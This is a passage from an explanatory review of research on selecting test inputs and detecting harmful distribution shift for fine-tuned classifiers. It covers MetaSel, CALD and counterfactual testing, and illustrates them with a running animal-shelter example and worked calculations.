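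The two ODIN scores indicate whether an image is close to or far from D_S and from D_T. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues expect the risk of error to depend on the combination of the two scores.

| Position of the image | Example at the shelter | Expected risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Near D_S and D_T | A kennel photograph that could pass for a web photograph | Lowest |
| Near D_S, far from D_T | A phone snapshot from a sunny lawn | Lower than when far from both |
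| Far from D_S and D_T | An infrared image | Higher than in the two rows above |
| Far from D_S, near D_T | A flash photograph taken through kennel bars | Not placed in the order |

They assume, but do not show, that M_T keeps some of what M_S learned, which may help it with the lawn snapshot even though the kennel photographs do not. To support their choice of inputs, they cite an ablation, an experiment that removes inputs to see whether performance drops. They report that every input contributed, but the details are in a replication package that they planned to release once a journal accepted the paper.

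Even a complete ablation would not confirm the order of risk. The small network learns from its training data how the four positions relate to errors, so the ODIN scores could improve the predictions whatever that relation is. Reporting M_T's error rate separately for each position would test the order directly.

The combination that the order leaves out, far from D_S and near D_T, may be the most common in practice. Most kennel photographs will fall into it if the source and target data differ a lot. Their risk probably depends on how many target examples the shelter had for fine-tuning, because M_T has to learn from those examples whatever the source data did not cover.

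The lawn snapshot may also be riskier than the order suggests. Because of feature distortion, M_T might misclassify it even if M_S does not.

### Examples of M_T's mistakes

To train MetaSel, the shelter needs labelled images on which it can check M_T's answers. Its fine-tuning photographs are labelled, but there are few of them, and M_T probably gets most of them right because it trained on them. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore add labelled test images from the source dataset. They keep only the images whose ODIN score from M_T is high enough to count as in-distribution, using a threshold that accepts 95% of target images. Their preliminary experiments suggested that these extra images made the error predictions much more accurate.

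However, the extra images may have been unusually helpful because the target test images are corrupted copies of the same source test images. MetaSel may therefore have trained on a clear picture of a cat, together with the information that M_T misclassified it, before ranking a darker copy of that picture. An image that is hard to classify when clear is likely to be hard when slightly darker too.

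The paper describes no step to keep such pairs apart. The shelter would have no clean copies of its new photographs, so it might see a smaller benefit. Training MetaSel on half of the source test images and testing it on corrupted copies of the other half would remove the overlap.

### The comparison with other methods

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a source network on each, then fine-tuned it on corrupted images from the same dataset. The corruptions were brightness, saturation, spatter, contrast, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and speckle noise, each at severity levels 2, 3 and 4. This gives 84 possible fine-tuned networks, and the study includes 68 of them.

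They compared MetaSel with ten other ways of ranking images. Three use only M_T's softmax probabilities. For an image with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, one method's score is 1 minus the largest probability, or 0.3. DeepGini's score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.46. The third method uses the gap between the top two probabilities, here 0.5, and treats a small gap as a sign of error.

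Three other methods measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. NNS averages M_T's probabilities for an image with those for its nearest neighbours in the test set. DATIS checks whether an image's nearest neighbours in the training set have the label that M_T predicts. TestRank trains a network on M_T's logits and on a graph of similar images.

The last method, Meta-model, is the most similar to MetaSel. It trains five more networks of the same design from different random weights, counts how many disagree with M_T, and combines that count with M_T's uncertainty. MetaSel instead compares M_T with M_S, which already exists.

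### Counting the errors found

The study measures success by test relative coverage (TRC). If b is the number of images that staff can label, then

TRC = errors found / min(b, all errors).

Suppose M_T misclassifies 800 of 10,000 photographs. If staff label 100 photographs, they can find at most 100 errors, so finding 72 gives a TRC of 0.72. If they label 1,000, they can find at most 800, so finding 600 gives a TRC of 0.75.

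The TRC expected by chance depends on M_T's error rate. With 100 labels, choosing photographs at random would give a TRC of about 0.08 in this example, but about 0.50 if M_T misclassified half the photographs. A high TRC is therefore less impressive for a network that makes many errors.

The paper reports MetaSel's advantage over another method as a share of the room for improvement:

improvement = (TRC of MetaSel − TRC of the other method) / (1 − TRC of the other method).

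An increase in TRC from 0.60 to 0.72 counts as a 30% improvement because 0.12 is 30% of the remaining 0.40. An increase from 0.95 to 0.965 also counts as 30%, but with 100 labels it means finding only 1.5 more errors, compared with 12 in the first case. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose this formula because dividing by the other method's TRC might overstate small gains. Their formula can also overstate small gains when the other method is already nearly perfect. For example, an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 means finding one more error with 100 labels, but it counts as a 50% improvement.

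At severity level 3, MetaSel's average improvement over the next best method was 30.1% when staff could label 1% of the test images, 33.1% at 3%, 33.4% at 5% and 27.7% at 10%. This comparison is demanding because the next best method was whichever of the ten did best in each case, which nobody could have known in advance. It was Meta-model in 43 of 92 cases, DATIS in 27 and NNS in 15.

The averages hide large differences between datasets, which appear when one averages the paper's individual results by dataset.

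| Dataset | Network | Images for pre-training | Images for fine-tuning | Improvement with 1% labelled | Improvement with 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 33% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet5 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 42% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 28% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet152 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 6% | 50% |

On CIFAR-100 with 1% of images labelled, MetaSel brought no improvement for three of the four corruptions, because the best other method already had a TRC at or close to 1. There was much more room to improve with 10% labelled. MetaSel was also more consistent than Meta-model. At level 3, with 1% to 10% of images labelled, MetaSel's TRC never fell below 0.61, while Meta-model's fell below 0.3 for some networks.

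Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that all the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. For each fine-tuned network, their test compares TRC across many labelling budgets, from 1% to 100% of the images. These comparisons are not independent, since the top 1% of a ranking is also part of its top 3%. MetaSel's performance at level 3, where it was at least as good as every other method for all 23 networks, is more persuasive, although the possible overlap between clean and corrupted images affects all of these results.

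MetaSel's running time is acceptable. Ranking a test set of 10,000 images took about 10 seconds for MNIST and 278 for CIFAR-100, compared with 1 and 26 seconds for the simplest softmax score. Computing ODIN scores for both networks takes up much of that time. Meta-model took 9 and 382 seconds, though on CIFAR-10 it was about twice as fast as MetaSel. Setup on CIFAR-100 took 15 minutes for MetaSel and about 130 for Meta-model. All of these times are short compared with the time people need to label hundreds of images.

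### The range of shifts in the study

The paper reports improvements over the next best method only for level 3. For levels 2 and 4, it reports improvements over Meta-model, DATIS and NNS, so only the comparison with Meta-model covers all three levels.

| Share of images labelled | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.1% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| 3% | 41.3% | 42.4% | 35.7% |
| 5% | 37.2% | 41.1% | 34.7% |
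| 10% | 31.0% | 33.4% | 28.5% |

The improvement was smallest at level 4, where it ranged from 32% to 38% over DATIS and from 33% to 53% over NNS. At level 2, it ranged from 37% to 39% over DATIS and from 39% to 56% over NNS.

These levels describe the gap between D_S and D_T. Every M_T was tested on the same corruption, at the same level, as its fine-tuning images, so D_U matched D_T. The results therefore support using MetaSel to check a newly fine-tuned network on kennel photographs. They do not show whether MetaSel would still work after the shelter bought another camera. Its estimates might then fail for the same reason as M_T's answers, since both come from training on images like those from the old camera.

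The study also cannot show how M_T's errors change with the severity of the shift. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left out level 1, at which M_S and M_T had nearly the same accuracy, and level 5, at which even people struggle to recognise the images. They also left out the hardest cases for fine-tuning, the corruptions for which it did not produce an accurate network. At level 3 these were contrast and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and speckle noise on CIFAR-100.

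TRC would not have been enough to answer that question anyway, because it measures how well a method finds errors, not how many there are. It could stay at 0.8 while M_T's error rate rose from 2% to 20%.

All the shifts were artificial, and no image was larger than 32 by 32 pixels. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues expect the method to work for text and audio classifiers too, perhaps with an OOD score other than ODIN.

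### Finding errors and estimating accuracy

If staff find 72 errors among the 100 photographs that MetaSel ranks highest, they cannot conclude that M_T is wrong 72% of the time, because MetaSel selects photographs that M_T is likely to misclassify. A random sample of 100 would give an unbiased estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 92%, that estimate would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, but the sample would contain only about eight errors for staff to study.

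*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested selection methods separately for finding errors, estimating accuracy and choosing examples for retraining. It compared 15 methods, none previously evaluated for all three purposes. They include DeepGini and two of the feature-based methods from the MetaSel study, but not MetaSel itself.

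The study uses 13 networks and three kinds of data: images, film reviews and Android apps. Its 1,640 experimental scenarios include corruption, adversarial changes, natural variation, changes over time and changes in class proportions. Of the 26 earlier papers on test selection that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 23 used images, only two covered natural shifts and none covered label shift.

Methods that favour a diverse set of inputs were the best at estimating accuracy, better even than methods designed for that purpose. Methods designed to choose examples for retraining were also worse at it than some others. The amount of labelling made little difference to how well methods found errors or estimated accuracy, but results for retraining fluctuated considerably. The most effective methods for finding errors tended to be slower.

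Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in how the 15 methods performed across types of shift. This makes it somewhat more plausible that results from corrupted images carry over to other shifts. But unlike MetaSel, none of these methods relies on the relation between M_S and M_T, which natural shifts could affect differently than corruptions do.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish errors from their causes. If all 72 errors at the shelter come from flash glare on metal bars, the staff have found only one problem. Finding 40 errors from six causes might be more useful, although the ranking's TRC would be lower. They therefore group the misclassified inputs by their features and count the groups as well as the errors. The result depends on whether each group corresponds to one cause.

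The shelter could divide its labels between the two purposes. With 50 random photographs, the standard error of its accuracy estimate would rise from 2.7 to 3.8 points, and it could use the other 50 labels to look for errors.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Sometimes the shelter cannot label anything soon and only needs a warning that M_T is doing badly on this week's photographs as a whole. A test of whether the inputs have changed would give too many warnings, because many changes do no harm. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan proposed a different test, Detectron, in 2023. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to monitor a different kind of model.

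At the shelter, Detectron would work roughly as follows:

1. Record M_T's answers on a batch of new photographs.
2. Train a small group of further classifiers to keep giving the right answers on familiar photographs while contradicting M_T's answers on the new ones.
3. Measure how often they succeed in disagreeing with M_T on the new batch.
4. Do the same with batches of familiar photographs that were not used for training.
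5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new batch is unusually high by comparison.

To encourage disagreement, the training loss rewards probability on every class except the one that M_T chose. If M_T's answer is ŷ and there are C classes, the loss for one photograph is

(1/(C − 1)) Σ_{c ≠ ŷ} −log q(c|x),

where q(c|x) is the new classifier's probability for class c. With probabilities of 0.7 for puppy, 0.2 for adult dog and 0.1 for cat, and "puppy" as M_T's answer, the loss is 1.96. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the classifier gives no probability to "puppy" and 0.5 to each of the others.

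The three-weight network that illustrated feature distortion also shows why disagreement is easier on unfamiliar inputs. No kennel photograph contains sunlight, so a classifier can change its response to sunlight, and thereby disagree with M_T on the lawn snapshots, without making new mistakes on kennel photographs. Disagreeing with M_T on an ordinary kennel photograph usually means misclassifying similar photographs that the classifier would otherwise get right.

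This makes the test more relevant to harm than a distance between inputs. If the shift affects only the background and the classifiers ignore backgrounds, they can't disagree any more than before. But even if the classifiers can disagree more, that does not prove that M_T is wrong. M_T may have learned the right response to sunlight during pre-training, even though many other responses would be consistent with the kennel photographs alone.

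### The same idea without retraining the whole model

Nguyen and colleagues apply forced disagreement to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which classify rows of a table. Developers pre-train a PFN on millions of artificial datasets. A hospital, for example, can then give it a table of labelled patients and some unlabelled ones, and the PFN predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. The labelled table plays a role similar to fine-tuning data, but no network is fine-tuned, so the results are only indirect evidence about M_T.

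Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD) holds back a small set of labelled, familiar examples, called the anchor set. For each new batch, it briefly trains the model's decoder (the layers that produce the final answer) to stay correct on the anchor set while contradicting the model's original answers on the batch. It then records the loss on the anchor set and restores the original weights. The experiments used 50 training steps and batches of 128 rows.

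A low anchor loss is the sign of a shift. On a familiar batch, contradicting the original answers conflicts with staying correct on the anchor set, so the anchor loss remains high. On an unfamiliar batch, there is less conflict. If g_a is the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss and η the step size, one small step changes the anchor loss by about

−η ( ‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ ).

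Suppose g_a is (1, 0). If g_e is (−0.6, 0.8), the sum in brackets is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the anchor loss falls by 0.4η. If g_e is (0, 1), the gradients are perpendicular and the anchor loss falls by η.

CALD repeats the procedure on 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the anchor loss for the new batch is lower than the losses for about 95% of the familiar ones. In theory, the false alarm rate on unchanged data is at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover the main experiments, in which Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate partly using data with known shifts. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection.

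They also prove that the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted batches, but only when the shift is very large. The proof's condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they estimated it. But when they measured the conflict between the gradients directly, it was weaker for shifted data on nine of the ten, as the explanation predicts.

### Alarms when accuracy has hardly changed

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. Some datasets were ordinary tables, and others contained features that a pre-trained network had computed from images or text. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and benign otherwise. Seven datasets fell into each group.

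The table shows how often several detectors were right when the threshold was set to give a 5% false alarm rate on unchanged data. Each figure is an average of the paper's results over the seven datasets in the group.

| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
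| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

The maximum mean discrepancy caught nearly all the harmful shifts, but mostly because it raised an alarm for nearly every shift. Of the detectors in the table, CALD with TabICL had the best balance between catching harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones. The ordinary softmax score was as good on harmful shifts and nearly as good on benign ones. The softmax score was also clearly better than CALD with TabPFN on harmful shifts and about equal on benign ones. Training a model to disagree may therefore add less than the theory suggests.

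Four of the benign datasets were especially difficult. The next table gives the AUROC for telling shifted batches from familiar ones. High values, though normally good, are a problem here because they mean the detector reacts strongly to a shift that the study classes as harmless.

| Dataset | Loss of accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Nearest neighbour | Maximum mean discrepancy | Mahalanobis | Energy | Softmax |
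|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | −2.3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Income | 3.1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Nearest-neighbour distance, maximum mean discrepancy and Mahalanobis distance each had an AUROC above 0.9 on all four datasets, but accuracy had improved on hospital readmission.

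Whether these count as false alarms depends on the threshold of 4.8 points, which comes from a statistical bound on how large a difference in accuracy chance could produce with 1,280 examples, not from how much loss a hospital or bank can tolerate. With ten times as many examples, the same bound would give about 1.5 points, and three of the four shifts would count as harmful. A bank that cares about a loss of 3 points might want the alarm on its credit data.

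Even with an agreed threshold, a detector that only looks at how the inputs have changed cannot always separate harmful shifts from benign ones. If the new distribution p_U contains only inputs that also occur in the old one, p_T, then

loss of accuracy = E_T[ (p_U(x, y)/p_T(x, y) − 1) · error(x, y) ],

where error is 1 if the model misclassifies the example and 0 otherwise. Only changes in how common the misclassified examples are affect the result.

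Suppose 45% of the shelter's photographs are sharp and taken indoors, 45% are sharp and taken outdoors, and 10% are blurry. M_T misclassifies all the blurry ones and no others. If the shelter starts taking all its sharp photographs outdoors, 45% of the photographs change type, but accuracy stays at 90%. If the share of blurry photographs instead rises to 20%, only 10% change type, but accuracy drops to 80%.

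Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest raising an alarm only if CALD detects a shift and the model's average confidence has also fallen by more than a set amount. The confidence condition can remove false alarms, but it can also suppress a correct alarm if the model remains confident while making more mistakes, which is a known problem under covariate shift.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

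If the shelter knows what has changed, it may be able to make the same change to photographs it has already labelled and count M_T's errors on them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for models that use tables of customer data.

They distinguish changes in the population from changes in how a system records it. Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the recorded activity of many subscribers drops to zero, they may have stopped listening, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the software may have failed to match listening records to accounts, in which case the subscribers' behaviour has not changed. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but the effects on the model differ.

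Two existing methods each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. A method based on optimal transport pairs each new record with an old labelled one and reuses the old label, so it assumes that the records have changed but the customers have not.

Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted leavers who really leave with the share of real leavers the model finds. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

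| What changed | Assuming the same F1 score as before | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was correct and badly when it was not. When both changes occurred together, it was better to assume that the F1 score had not changed. The error of that assumption is the actual change in F1, which was smaller with both changes than with either alone, so the two effects probably partly cancelled out.

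Leest and colleagues reproduce data faults and population changes in the labelled data. They use records from the data-processing software to identify faults such as missing values, outdated values or failed matches, then create the same faults in the labelled examples. They adjust for population changes separately.

Suppose 80% of the shelter's labelled photographs are indoor and 20% are outdoor. M_T is right on 95% of the indoor ones and 85% of the outdoor ones. This month, half of the new photographs are outdoor, and a software update now compresses every image heavily. When the shelter applies the same compression to its labelled photographs, M_T's accuracy drops to 90% on the indoor ones and 60% on the outdoor ones.

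| Changes reproduced | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 93% |
| More outdoor photographs | 90% |
| Heavier compression | 84% |
| Both | 75% |

The table also shows that fixing the compression would gain the shelter 15 points with the current mix of photographs, compared with 9 with the old mix, because compression does more damage on outdoor photographs. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, Leest and colleagues found that accounting for both kinds of change generally improved estimates of current performance and of the gain from a repair.

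The shelter must know about the compression and be able to reproduce it, so it could not test a night camera this way. The old labels must also still be correct. If the shelter had since raised its age limit for puppies, it would first have to relabel the photographs of young dogs.
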